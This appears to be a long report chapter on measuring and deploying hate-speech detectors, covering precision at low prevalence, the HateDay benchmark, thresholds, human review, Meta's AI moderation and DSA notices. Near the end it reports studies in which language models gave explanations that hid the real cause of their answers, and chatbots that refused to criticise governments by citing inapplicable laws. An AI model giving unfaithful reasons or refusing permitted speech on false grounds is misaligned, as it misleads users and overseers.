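Suppose a detector has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate. On a balanced test set of 1,000 abusive and 1,000 acceptable posts, it correctly flags 800 and wrongly flags 50. Its precision is 800 / 850, or about 94%.

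The same detector then scores a million posts, of which 0.7% are hateful, the average that *HateDay* found on Twitter. Of the 7,000 hateful posts, it flags 80%, or 5,600. Of the 993,000 acceptable posts, it flags 5%, or 49,650. Precision is now 5,600 / 55,250, or about 10%. In general:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / [recall × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence)]

where FPR is the false positive rate. The table applies this formula to the same detector at different levels of prevalence.

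| Where the posts come from | Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A balanced test set | 50% | 94% |
| The average dataset in Vidgen and Derczynski's review | 36.7% | 90% |
| Tweets from India | 1.7% | 22% |
| The average across *HateDay*'s samples | 0.7% | 10% |
| Tweets from Kenya | 0.2% | 3% |

Better recall barely improves precision when hateful posts are rare. Four language models recently scored above 95% on HateCheck, averaged over hateful and acceptable sentences. At 0.7% prevalence, a model with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate would still have only 12% precision. For half of its flags to be correct, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.7%. A test set with 500 acceptable posts can't measure a rate that low, because 0.5% and 1% differ by only two or three posts.

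The formula is also accurate only if both error rates are the same on real posts as on test posts. The false positive rate may improve, since datasets built by keyword search contain many acceptable posts that resemble abuse, while most real posts are about everyday topics. Recall is more likely to get worse, because the training and test posts usually came from the same search.

### Test posts that resemble the training posts

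By 2018, two research teams had reported F1 scores of 93% or more on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, reran both teams' code and found that information about the test posts had leaked into training. One team had used the whole labelled dataset to learn how to represent words as numbers before setting aside posts for testing. The other had duplicated posts from the rarer classes before splitting the dataset, so copies of the same tweet could appear in both the training and test sets. After these mistakes were corrected, both detectors had F1 scores below 80%.

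On other Twitter datasets, the scores fell below 50%. Some of that drop probably reflects different definitions of hate speech, which a further test on the original dataset avoids. A few accounts wrote most of that dataset's hateful tweets, so an ordinary random split puts tweets by the same people in the training and test sets. When Arango and colleagues tested only on users who were absent from training, F1 averaged across the classes fell below 44%. Because the labels and the definition hadn't changed, this drop shows that much of what the detectors had learned was how a few people write.

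A team can avoid this by dividing its data by author, but only if it knows which posts share an author. The organisers of HatEval declined to tell Arango and colleagues, citing privacy and arguing that detection should focus on language rather than users. Tonneau and colleagues found a good compromise for their 2026 audit of Twitter by replacing account numbers with scrambled codes, which show that two tweets have the same author without directly naming the account.

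### A random day on Twitter

*HateDay* tests detectors on a random sample of ordinary tweets instead of collected datasets. The researchers started with all public tweets from a 24-hour period that began on 21 September 2022, captured about ten minutes after posting, before Twitter had much time to remove any. They dropped retweets and drew 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where Twitter users mainly write in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), for a total of 240,000.

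Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label was final. They followed detailed guidelines and practised on batches of 100 posts until they agreed well enough. Offensive tweets contained insults, threats or swearing but didn't attack anyone for belonging to a group. All three agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but high agreement is easier to reach when most tweets are plainly neutral.

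The researchers measured detectors by average precision. To calculate it, they ranked the posts from highest score to lowest, computed the precision down to each hateful post, and averaged these figures. If the only three hateful posts are in places 1, 4 and 10, precision at those points is 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and average precision is (100% + 50% + 30%) / 3, or 60%. The measure needs no threshold, and it drops quickly when many acceptable posts rank near the top.

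Across the models tested, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck's invented sentences, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on *HateDay*.

These three figures exaggerate how much worse the detectors became. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the prevalence of hateful content. That is 0.7% for *HateDay* but about 69% for the English HateCheck, where 2,563 of the 3,728 sentences are hateful. A score of 9.4% on *HateDay* is therefore about 13 times what a random ranking would get. Even so, the best model did not reach 50% precision and 50% recall at the same threshold in any language or country.

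The table shows the average precision of Perspective, which was usually the best detector.

| Language | Academic datasets | *HateDay* |
|---|---|---|
| French | 40% | 38% |
| Spanish | 51% | 34% |
| German | 54% | 19% |
| Portuguese | 31% | 15% |
| Indonesian | 66% | 11% |
| Arabic | 19% | 10% |
| English | 59% | 10% |
| Turkish (not officially supported) | 31% | 7% |

On real tweets, Perspective worked far better in French and Spanish than in Indonesian and English, the two languages where a buyer relying on the academic datasets would have expected it to work best.

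*HateDay* reports that the best detectors averaged 23.1% in European languages and 9.3% in the others. French and Spanish account for most of that gap, and the detectors did no better in English than in Arabic or Indonesian. Differences in prevalence also make the scores hard to compare. Perspective scored 43% on Indian tweets and 10% on English ones, but hate was about four times as common in the Indian sample, and both scores are about 25 times what chance would produce.

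### What the detectors confused and what they missed

Many of the false positives were offensive tweets. On average, they made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in a sample, and in Arabic, English and Portuguese they outnumbered the hateful tweets in that top 50. Offensive tweets contain the same swear words as hate speech and are much more common, with 2.5 offensive tweets for every hateful one in French and 19 in Portuguese.

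That ratio affects precision even if a detector's only false positives are offensive tweets. Suppose it catches 80% of hateful tweets, wrongly flags 10% of offensive ones and never flags a neutral one. For every 100 hateful tweets in French, it flags 80 tweets correctly and 25 wrongly, a precision of 76%. In Portuguese, it flags 80 correctly and 190 wrongly, a precision of 30%. Many academic datasets contain a very different mix of insults and hate, so testing on them can't reveal this problem.

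The neutral tweets with high scores often quoted hate to question it. Others were replies that might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without the tweet they answered.

The researchers also looked at hateful tweets that fell outside the top 1% of scores. Attacks over politics made up a larger share of these misses than of all hate in 10 of the 12 samples, and attacks over gender did so in seven. Attacks over religion made up a smaller share in 10. This fits the mismatch between the targets in academic datasets and those in real traffic, since detectors miss more of the kinds of attack that are underrepresented in their training data.

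Many of the estimates in *HateDay* are rough because its samples contain between 31 and 430 hateful tweets. Perspective's score for Arabic, for example, is 10.2%, with a margin of error of 5.6 points. The study also covers only one platform on one day, and the researchers could test only public detectors, without the account histories and user reports that platforms also use.

The results for language models are the weakest part of *HateDay*. It tested two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, each with 8 billion parameters. Each model gave three yes-or-no answers per tweet, and the score was the share of "hateful" answers. This allows only four possible scores, so thousands of tweets tie and a good ranking is almost impossible. The test isn't a fair basis for *HateDay*'s conclusion that trained classifiers beat language models.

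### How far stronger models have changed the picture

A 2026 follow-up audit by the same team applied Twitter's own policy to 30,000 random tweets per language. That policy covers groups defined by traits such as race, religion and gender, but not by politics. The measured prevalence of hate speech fell to 0.29%, partly because of this narrower definition. Average precision for the best classifier in each language ranged from 2% in Turkish to 31% in French, similar to the earlier results. GPT-5.1 is far more capable than the models in *HateDay*, but it too combined high recall with very low precision.

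The prompt may explain part of that. The researchers told GPT-5.1 to count "subtle or implicit negativity toward a group" as hate, while the annotators' definition required a direct attack or the promotion of violence. A model that followed the prompt would flag posts that the annotators had correctly labeled as not hateful. The researchers used only one prompt, and one closer to the annotators' guidelines might have done better.

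Uncertain labels also limit how well any model can score, because no model can match them perfectly except by luck. The annotators agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50. In one analysis of 423 hateful tweets, all three annotators had independently called only 103 hateful.

Other recent tests use collected datasets, and their results depend heavily on the dataset chosen. In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b was 93.2% accurate on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, but only 75.7% accurate on another collection. A simple method that weights individual words reached 89.7% on the Stormfront posts, so changing the dataset affected accuracy much more than replacing this method with a modern language model. Results also vary by language. *Explain the Flag* (2026) found that both Claude and a Llama-based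 model had lower precision in Greek than the systems it tested in English and French.

Stronger models have nearly solved the simple invented sentences, but results on random traffic have improved much less. Models newer than GPT-5.1 may do better on random traffic, particularly with a carefully written policy. A site can find out only by testing them on its own posts.

### Systems that disagree about the same posts

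A test of one detector also reveals little about another. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave the same synthetic English sentences to seven systems: four general language models, two moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective. The hateful sentences, about 958,500 in all, each combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase and, in most cases, a call to act on it. Because every group appeared with the same phrases, differences in results between groups came from the systems.

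Average scores on these sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's service. Systems with different scores can still make the same decisions, because each has its own scale. Mistral's service flags posts that score above about 0.63, while OpenAI's appears to use a cut-off of about 0.40. But the gaps between systems also varied by group. For attacks on "woke people", OpenAI's service averaged 0.42, close to its cut-off, while Mistral's averaged 0.94. Presumably, Mistral's would flag nearly all of these sentences and OpenAI's would miss many.

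The systems also scored praise differently. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's averaged 0.03. When a sentence praised Black people but used a slur for them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored it between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's service scored it between 0.02 and 0.14. A moderator would want to know who was speaking before deciding which score was right.

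Some of the variation between systems reflects disagreement about policy rather than error. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate speech, and scores varied most for groups that many policies leave out, such as animal rights activists. A platform that supplies its own rules should see less variation. The systems date from 2024 and the test sentences follow templates, so the exact figures won't hold today. But *xList-Hate* (2026), drawing on several studies, describes marked disagreement between language models over the same content. A site that changes supplier but keeps its old threshold of 0.8 is therefore in effect changing what it allows without announcing it.

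### A test plan

The test sample should be a random sample of the posts that would reach the detector after any spam filter. It should cover several weeks, because an election or a football final changes what people write. Annotators should apply the site's written rule without seeing the detector's scores. Their attention will drift as they read thousands of harmless posts in a row. Tonneau and colleagues hid four known examples of hate or other prohibited content in every batch of 2,500 tweets, and returned the whole batch to any annotator who missed them.

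Disputed posts should stay in the sample. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) compared hate-speech classification systems on 868 posts, after dropping 132 on which two lay annotators disagreed. Dropping disputed posts gives clean labels but removes many of the hardest cases, which the detector will still face in use. *Explain the Flag* handled borderline posts better by scoring its system under several rules for labelling them, and the results differed between rules.

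The size of the sample depends mostly on recall, because only abusive posts count towards it:

abusive posts needed = recall × (1 − recall) × (1.96 / margin of error)²

If a team expects 80% recall and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, it needs 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 / 0.05)², or about 246, abusive posts, where 1.96 is the value for a 95% confidence interval. Dividing that number by the share of posts that are abusive gives the number of random posts to label.

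| Margin of error for recall | Abusive posts needed | Random posts at 1.7% prevalence | At 0.7% | At 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 3,600 | 8,900 | 31,000 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 14,500 | 35,100 | 123,000 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 40,200 | 97,600 | 341,500 |

Getting a margin of 5 points at 0.7% prevalence would take three annotators about 293 hours in total, if each spends ten seconds on every post. At $15 an hour, that costs roughly $4,400. A large platform can easily afford this, but a small forum may have to accept a margin of 10 points.

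Precision takes much less labelling to measure than recall. A random sample of 400 flagged posts is enough to estimate it to within 5 points, however rare abuse is. Labelling a modest number of unflagged posts gives only a rough estimate of recall. In the example of a million posts, the detector misses 1,400 hateful posts among the 944,750 it doesn't flag. A random sample of 5,000 unflagged posts would contain about seven hateful ones, each representing 189 posts in the full set. By chance the team might easily find four or 12 instead, and would then estimate recall at 88% or 71%. Leaving low-scoring posts out of the sample is worse, because the estimate then ignores the abusive posts that the detector scored lowest.

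Small samples also need a suitable confidence interval, such as the Wilson interval. If a detector catches all 31 hateful posts in a sample, the simple formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval puts recall between 89% and 100%. If the detector catches 25 of the 31, the Wilson interval runs from 64% to 91%. For average precision, a team can use the bootstrap. The team draws thousands of new samples from the original one, allowing repeats, recalculates the score for each and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. If some authors wrote many of the posts, the team should draw authors rather than single posts.

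Each language needs its own sample and interval, and so does each country where people use the same language differently. A combined figure mostly reflects the language with the most posts. A team that can't find enough abusive posts in Turkish should describe the detector as untested in Turkish instead of applying the English result. The same applies to error rates by group.

Finally, the team has to measure the detector's performance at the threshold the site will use. It should choose the threshold on one set of posts and test it on another, because a threshold chosen on the test posts will look better than it is. It should then publish precision, recall, the false positive rate and the expected number of flagged posts per day at that threshold. For a language model that answers only yes or no, it should publish these figures for the exact prompt and model version the site will use. Average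 precision is still useful for choosing between detectors, but it doesn't measure how likely the site is to remove an acceptable post. If the team changes the threshold, prompt or model, it has to repeat the measurements.

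## Putting a detector into use: thresholds, actions and human review

The score at which a site should remove a post depends on how bad a wrong removal is compared with a missed abusive post. That is a value judgement, which test results can't settle. If scores are true probabilities, a short calculation turns that judgement into a threshold.

### From costs to a threshold

Let C_FP be the cost of wrongly removing an acceptable post and C_FN the cost of leaving an abusive one online. If a post has probability p of being abusive, removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it up has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Removal costs less when (1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

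p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrong removal is four times as bad as a missed abusive post, the threshold for removal is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5, and if a wrong removal is 19 times as bad, it is 0.95. A site that removes posts scoring above 0.8 because its supplier chose that setting has accepted the four-to-one ratio, even if nobody there discussed it.

The same reasoning applies to the invented detector in the opening section, whose lower threshold caught 110 more abusive posts but wrongly flagged 540 more. That is 4.9 wrong flags for each extra abusive post caught, so removing posts at the lower threshold makes sense only if missing an abusive post does about five times as much harm as a wrong removal. Many people would accept that ratio for death threats, but few would for ordinary insults. A site should therefore set separate thresholds for different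 kinds of abuse if its detector can tell them apart. If missing a threat is four times as bad as a wrong removal, the threshold for threats should be 0.2.

### When a score of 0.8 doesn't mean 80%

Scores are calibrated if they match real frequencies, so that 80% of the posts scoring 0.8 are abusive. Calibration can fail as soon as a detector leaves the test set. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a set where half the posts are abusive. A score of 0.8 there means odds of 4 to 1 that the post is abusive. On a site where only 0.7% of posts are abusive, the odds for the same post are much lower:

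4 × (0.007 / 0.993) ≈ 0.028

A post with this score has about a 2.7% probability of being abusive, so a site that removed such posts would be wrong about 97% of the time. To act only on posts with a true probability above 80%, the site would need a threshold of about 0.998.

The calculation assumes that abusive and acceptable posts on the site resemble their counterparts in the test set. It is safer for the team to sort real posts into bands by score, label a few hundred from each band, and treat the share that is abusive as the true probability for that band.

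The team should repeat this check for each group it can identify. Only half of the posts in African American English (AAE) that score 0.8 might be abusive, even if 80% of all posts with that score are. A single threshold would then hold AAE speakers to a stricter standard than everyone else. People who speak AAE should label the AAE posts.

### Costs that fall on different people

The formula adds up harms as if one person bore them all. But a wrong removal harms the person who wrote the post, missed abuse harms its target, and a company that may bear neither harm picks the threshold. The company also has its own costs, such as reviewers' wages and lost advertising, which could lead it to choose a different threshold.

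Total harm doesn't show how the harm is divided among groups. If most of the 540 extra wrong flags fall on Black users who describe racism, while most of the 110 extra catches protect other people, the lower threshold may reduce total harm and still leave Black users worse off. A site can guard against this by capping the false positive rate for every group before it minimises the total. It should also publish how much worse it judged one kind of error to be than the other, since users can argue about "four to one" much more easily than about a threshold of "0.8".

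### Milder actions than removal

A site can do several things with a flagged post besides removing it.

| Action | What a false positive costs | What abuse still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the post | The author's words disappear | Little, except what people read before the removal |
| Hiding it until a reader clicks | The author loses some readers | Anyone who clicks sees it, perhaps including the target |
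| Reducing its reach, by no longer recommending it | The author loses readers, often without knowing why | Followers and the target may still see it |
| Covering it with a warning screen | Readers see an innocent author marked as offensive | Readers who choose to look see it |
| Asking the author to reconsider before posting | The author loses a few seconds and may feel insulted | Anything the author posts anyway |
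| Putting it in a review queue | A reviewer spends time on it | The post stays up until someone reads it, unless the site holds it back |

Kiritchenko and colleagues also suggest "quarantining", in which the site holds back a suspicious message and lets the recipient decide whether to read it. This suits private messages, where the recipient is the person most at risk.

The threshold formula extends to all these actions:

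threshold = harm of acting wrongly / (harm of acting wrongly + harm that the action prevents)

A mild action does less harm when it is wrong, so a platform can set a lower threshold and accept more false positives. But a mild action also prevents less abuse, which is a reason to raise the threshold again. A warning screen may suit a borderline insult, but it is a poor response to a post that publishes someone's home address, because anyone who wants the address can click through it.

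The case for reducing reach is strongest if recommendation systems spread hate. *HateDay* suggests they might, because two-thirds of social media users report seeing hate speech often, yet it made up less than 2% of tweets in every sample. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because at the average prevalence of 0.7%, someone who reads 200 random posts a day would see a hateful one on most days even without a recommendation system.

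### A trial of prompts on Twitter

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a randomised experiment in which Twitter tested prompts over six weeks in early 2021. It covered 219,052 users who had written an English reply that scored above a threshold for offensive content. Half saw a message asking whether they wanted to review the reply, with buttons to edit it, delete it or post it unchanged. The other half saw no message. Before the trial, annotators judged 95% of a sample of such replies to be toxic, so by that broad standard few prompts were false positives.

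Users who received prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, an average of 5.80 each instead of 6.20. They didn't reply significantly less overall, which suggests that the prompts didn't drive them out of conversations.

Users posted 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. When the researchers compared 100 revised replies with the originals, 37 were less offensive, 60 were equally offensive and 3 were more offensive. In 18 of the 100, the author had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. Altogether, the prompts stopped or softened about 17% of the replies that triggered them.

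The researchers counted offensive replies with the same detector that triggered the prompts. If asterisks lowered a reply's score, some of the 6.4% drop came from people learning to evade the detector. But evasion can't explain all the results, because people outside the trial also sent slightly fewer offensive replies to the prompted users (2.9% of replies, against 3.1% for the control group).

People became more likely to ignore the prompt each time they saw it, so a permanent version might have less effect than it did in a six-week trial. Twitter paid for the study and employed all three researchers. They didn't study how people felt about the prompts, and they acknowledge that someone defending themselves against abuse might find a prompt unjustified.

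The results allow a rough estimate of the threshold for prompts. Suppose again that a missed abusive post does 1 unit of harm and a wrong removal does 4, and that a wrong prompt does a hundredth of the harm of a wrong removal, or 0.04. A prompt prevents at most about 17% of the harm of an abusive post, or 0.17. The threshold is then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.17), or about 0.19, compared with 0.8 for removal. A site can therefore show prompts for many posts that it could not justify deleting. Prompts would still be a weak defence against threats, since most people sent their replies anyway.

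### Prior restraint and proportionality

A site can also block a post before anyone sees it. In *No amount of "AI" in content moderation will solve filtering's prior-restraint problem*, Llansó (2020) objects that this is prior restraint, which means stopping speech before publication instead of dealing with it afterwards. Prior restraint is especially hard to justify under human-rights law, and Llansó argues that more accurate models won't remove the problem.

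The objection to filtering posts before publication doesn't depend on error rates, because a filter has to check everyone's posts, including those of people who have never broken a rule. Readers also can't dispute a decision about a post they never saw, whereas if a post is removed after publication, some of them may remember it and complain.

The usual reply is that waiting harms targets. Removing a threat can't undo its effect on a woman who has already read it, and a home address can spread within minutes. Abusive posts often stay up, as Tonneau and colleagues found when they checked hateful tweets five months later. The law on prior restraint also mainly limits governments, and a private forum may choose what it publishes. This last point is much weaker when a law requires the filter, or when a platform is so large that people who lose access to it lose most of their audience.

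International law has a test for such conflicts. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a restriction on expression must pass three requirements, and it must serve a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights. The covenant binds states, but in 2018 the UN's special rapporteur on free expression urged platforms to follow human-rights law as well. For a detector, the requirements work roughly like this:

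- **Legality:** the site has published a rule clear enough for users to know what it forbids. A secret threshold for "toxicity" doesn't meet this standard.
- **Necessity:** no milder action would protect the target. If a warning screen would be enough, removal fails.
- **Proportionality:** the restriction doesn't do more harm than its aim can justify, counting the acceptable posts that it also catches.

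Blocking before publication could pass this test for a narrow class of posts, such as explicit threats and private addresses, if a person checks each one promptly. Blocking insults would almost certainly fail it. The Twitter prompt largely avoids the objection because the author can always post anyway. The objection still applies to a detector that deletes a post one second after publication, even though the post was technically public.

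### How much there is to review

Reviewers who check flagged posts can prevent many wrong removals, but only if there are enough of them. *HateDay* measured how many tweets moderators would have to read if they worked from the highest score down. The table adds the number of moderators needed for one day's English tweets, assuming ten seconds per tweet and eight-hour shifts.

| Share of tweets reviewed | Hate caught in most languages and countries | English tweets to read | People needed |
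|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20–40% | 510,000 | About 180 |
| 10% | 70–90% | 5.1 million | About 1,770 |

Reading ten times as many tweets catches only about two to four times as much hate. If 0.7% of tweets are hateful and the top 10% of scores contain 80% of them, a moderator reads about 18 tweets to find one. The share caught also varies by language, and reviewing 10% of Turkish tweets would catch only 40% of the hate. For Kenya, reviewing 10% means reading 19,300 tweets, which seven people could do in a day.

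Platforms' private data and models should reduce this workload. But the figures don't account for reviewers' mistakes, so they overstate how productive reviewing would be.

### Which posts people should see

When reviewers can't read everything, the site has to choose which posts they check. Starting with the posts the detector scores highest makes sense if only people may remove posts, but it makes less sense if the detector can act alone, because checking a post that is 99% likely to be abusive rarely changes the outcome.

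The cost formula shows which posts people should review. Suppose that a missed abusive post costs 1, a wrong removal costs 4 and a review costs 0.1, and that reviewers are always right. Removing a post without review has the lowest expected cost only when 4 × (1 − p) is below 0.1, which means p is above 0.975. Leaving it up without review has the lowest expected cost when p is below 0.1. Posts with p between 0.1 and 0.975 should go to a reviewer. Having reviewers available therefore raises the threshold for automatic removal from 0.8 to 0.975.

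In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared ways of choosing which comments to send to a limited number of moderators. They found that sending the comments the model was least certain about consistently worked better than sending those with the highest toxicity scores.

Under this design, reviewers never see the mistakes that the detector makes with high confidence, such as the false positives on TikTok comments that criticised immigration policy. A site that uses it should also send reviewers a random sample of the posts that the detector handled alone.

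Detectors can also save reviewers' time by screening out posts that are unlikely to be abusive. In 2025 Meta used language models to remove posts from the review queue when the models were confident that the posts broke no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. When the models are wrong, abuse goes unreviewed, which harms the people it targets, including those who reported a post and were counting on someone to read it.

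In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), people wrote rules in advance describing the kinds of post on which the model could act alone, instead of judging each post themselves. A moderator might, for example, let the model remove posts that contain a particular threat but not posts that merely contain a swear word. In a randomised experiment, this approach showed promise in improving on the model's own decisions. It suits small communities whose moderators know the local slang. A careless rule could still cause harm. If a moderator trusted the model on every post containing "gay", for instance, the rule would restore the bias that others have worked to remove.

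### Reviewers who defer to the model

Human review helps only if reviewers are willing to overrule the detector. People tend to accept automated advice too readily, which is known as automation bias, and moderators with only a few seconds per post have a strong incentive to do so.

Reviewers who accept flags without thinking can greatly increase the number of wrongful removals. The detector in the opening section flagged 600 acceptable posts as abusive. If reviewers judge each one independently and make mistakes on 10%, they wrongly remove 60. If they accept the flag without thinking on half the posts and make mistakes on 10% of the rest, they wrongly remove 300 plus 30, or 330. The site could truthfully tell users in both cases that a person had checked every removal.

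Reviewers may also slip into the opposite habit of pressing "keep" without reading, because that choice is nearly always right when 17 of every 18 posts in a queue are harmless.

A site can reduce deference to the detector by hiding the score until the reviewer has decided, and by showing the conversation around a post rather than the words that raised the score. It can also mix in unflagged posts and posts with known answers, as Tonneau and colleagues did with their annotators. To measure deference, it can give a second reviewer the same posts without saying that the detector flagged them. If the second reviewer rejects 30% of the flags and the first rejects 2%, the first is probably approving them out of habit. Higher hourly pay and fewer posts per shift would also help, since reviewers can't think carefully about a post in three seconds.

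### Meta's move to AI moderation

Meta is replacing many of its human reviewers with language models, the largest test of these questions so far. In January 2025 it cut back its automated scanning, saying it caused too many mistakes. By December it reported promising tests of newer models and planned to move to them over the next few years. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share of correct removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. It also put wrong removals at less than 0.1% of all content, which could still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes among the quarter's hundreds of billions of posts.

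In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside contractors and use the new systems wherever they consistently beat its existing methods (Meta, 2026). People would still make the riskiest decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The announcement gave no results for hate speech or harassment, where the meaning of a post depends much more on who is speaking.

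The later claim that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people comes from internal tests, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. The models also found 10% more violations in those tests. By then, language models had taken over more than half of the review requests that people used to handle, and Meta planned to raise this to 90% for some types of content. Insiders complained that the change was too fast and that the company had too few measures of performance, which Meta denied.

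*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays a New York Times report about people who lost their accounts by mistake, including a couple whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers. The accusations described were fraud and child exploitation, not hate speech. Users also complained, and more than 60,000 people signed a petition asking for explanations and human review. Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, those cases are poor evidence against the new systems, but they still illustrate what happens when users can't get an automated mistake in front of someone able to correct it.

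In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the new systems struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and wrongly removed posts. They described "skeleton teams" and said users found it harder to get mistakes fixed, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). One employee tried to contact certain teams and found they no longer existed. Meta rejected claims of political bias and repeated the 13% figure.

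Accounts like these can reveal problems that an average hides, but they can't show how common the problems are, and employees whose colleagues have lost their jobs have reasons to be critical. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds a count by the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. But the group may have been looking harder in 2026, and the count doesn't separate AI mistakes from correct decisions or human mistakes.

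Meta's figure of "13% fewer mistakes" leaves out at least as much. It could mean a drop in the error rate from 10% to 8.7% or from 30% to 26.1%, and it doesn't separate wrong removals from missed violations. It also omits the number of removals. If people remove 1,000 posts and 100 of those removals are wrong, a model that removes 1,500 posts with an error rate of 8.7% wrongly removes about 130.

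An average can also improve while some users' treatment gets worse. Suppose people misjudge 10% of posts in every language, and 80% of posts are in English. If a model misjudges 7.1% of English posts and 15% of the rest, its average error rate is 8.7%, about 13% better than people. Meta's claim and its employees' complaints about other languages would then both be true.

It also matters which human reviewers a system is compared with. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes comparing the systems with the company's most experienced reviewers before deployment. Matching them would be impressive, but the company hasn't said whether the 13% came from that comparison. A faulty model can also make the same mistake everywhere at once, whereas people's mistakes are scattered. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives, according to its *Integrity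 Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

The best public evidence in Meta's favour is that removals didn't become less accurate overall. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of June 2026. These figures combine all policies, all languages, and both human and automated decisions, so hate speech removals could be far less accurate. They also don't measure how much abuse stayed up.

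The Oversight Board's *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* calls the change promising but risky. The board, which reviews Meta's decisions, sees benefits for reviewers' welfare and for languages with little training data, and asks for published assessments and independent oversight. A useful assessment would test the systems on random posts in each language and report wrong removals and missed abuse separately. Meta has the posts and reviewers needed for this, but it may not keep enough reviewers for long.

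## Explaining decisions, hearing appeals and answering to outsiders

Suppose a woman in Lyon replies to a post that calls refugees parasites. She writes, "My neighbours are refugees, and anyone who calls them parasites should be ashamed." A detector flags her reply because it contains the word "parasites", and the platform removes it. She won't get it back unless she finds out it was removed and can reach someone who can restore it.

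In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, governs how the platform must treat her. The text that the Council of the EU prepared for signature in September 2022 sets out what she can demand at each step.

### The notice

Under Article 17, the platform must send her a "statement of reasons" by the day the restriction starts. It has to cover:

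- what the platform did to the post and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long
- the facts it relied on, including whether somebody had reported the post
- whether software found the post or took the decision
- which law or platform rule the post breaks, and why
- how she can challenge the decision

The duty also applies when a platform suspends an account or reduces a post's reach. The notice helps authors most when reach is reduced, because they can hardly discover that for themselves.

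The reasons a platform gives a user must be specific enough for her to use her right to challenge them. "Your post violates our hate speech policy" gives her nothing to dispute. To make the notice usable, the platform would need to quote the passage, explain that it took the passage as her own description of refugees, and tell her that no person had read it. She could then correct the mistake in one sentence.

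Users also need to know who wanted their post removed. In 2021 the Oversight Board examined an Instagram post about Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, that Meta had removed by mistake. The board asked Meta to tell users whether a removal came from its own rules, a government request or a government's claim that the post broke national law. The source matters because users can argue with Meta about its own rules but may need a lawyer to answer a government. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* reports that the company now gives more detail when it restricts a post after a formal government report.

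Giving specific reasons for a decision can help abusers evade the detector, as some users did in Twitter's trial of prompts by disguising their swear words. But to appeal, users only need to know which rule they were judged to have broken and in which passage, so the platform can withhold the detector's score. Determined abusers can learn to evade the detector by trial and error anyway.

### Highlighted words and written reasons

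A platform could also show her which words raised the score, in her case "parasites". This could accurately describe what the detector did, and it would help an engineer find the fault. But it is a poor reason to give an author, because the rule forbids using the word to demean refugees, which she didn't do, and not the word itself.

Language models can write the reasons for a decision in full sentences, which are much easier to read. *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, a study from ECNL, a European group that works on civic freedoms, counts clearer explanations and faster appeals among the most promising uses of these models. It describes their use as blunt removal tools as a threat, and argues for using them to support human decisions instead of replacing them.

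A written reason can sound convincing and still not be the cause of the decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions but didn't mention the pattern in their explanations. On questions involving social stereotypes, the models gave stereotyped answers and gave other reasons for them. Those models are long out of date, so the size of the effect may have changed.

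Newer models also give wrong reasons. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested how willing chatbots were to criticise governments. Some refused and cited local laws that didn't apply where the user was, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. A moderation notice that cited the wrong law would mislead the author of a removed post in the same way.

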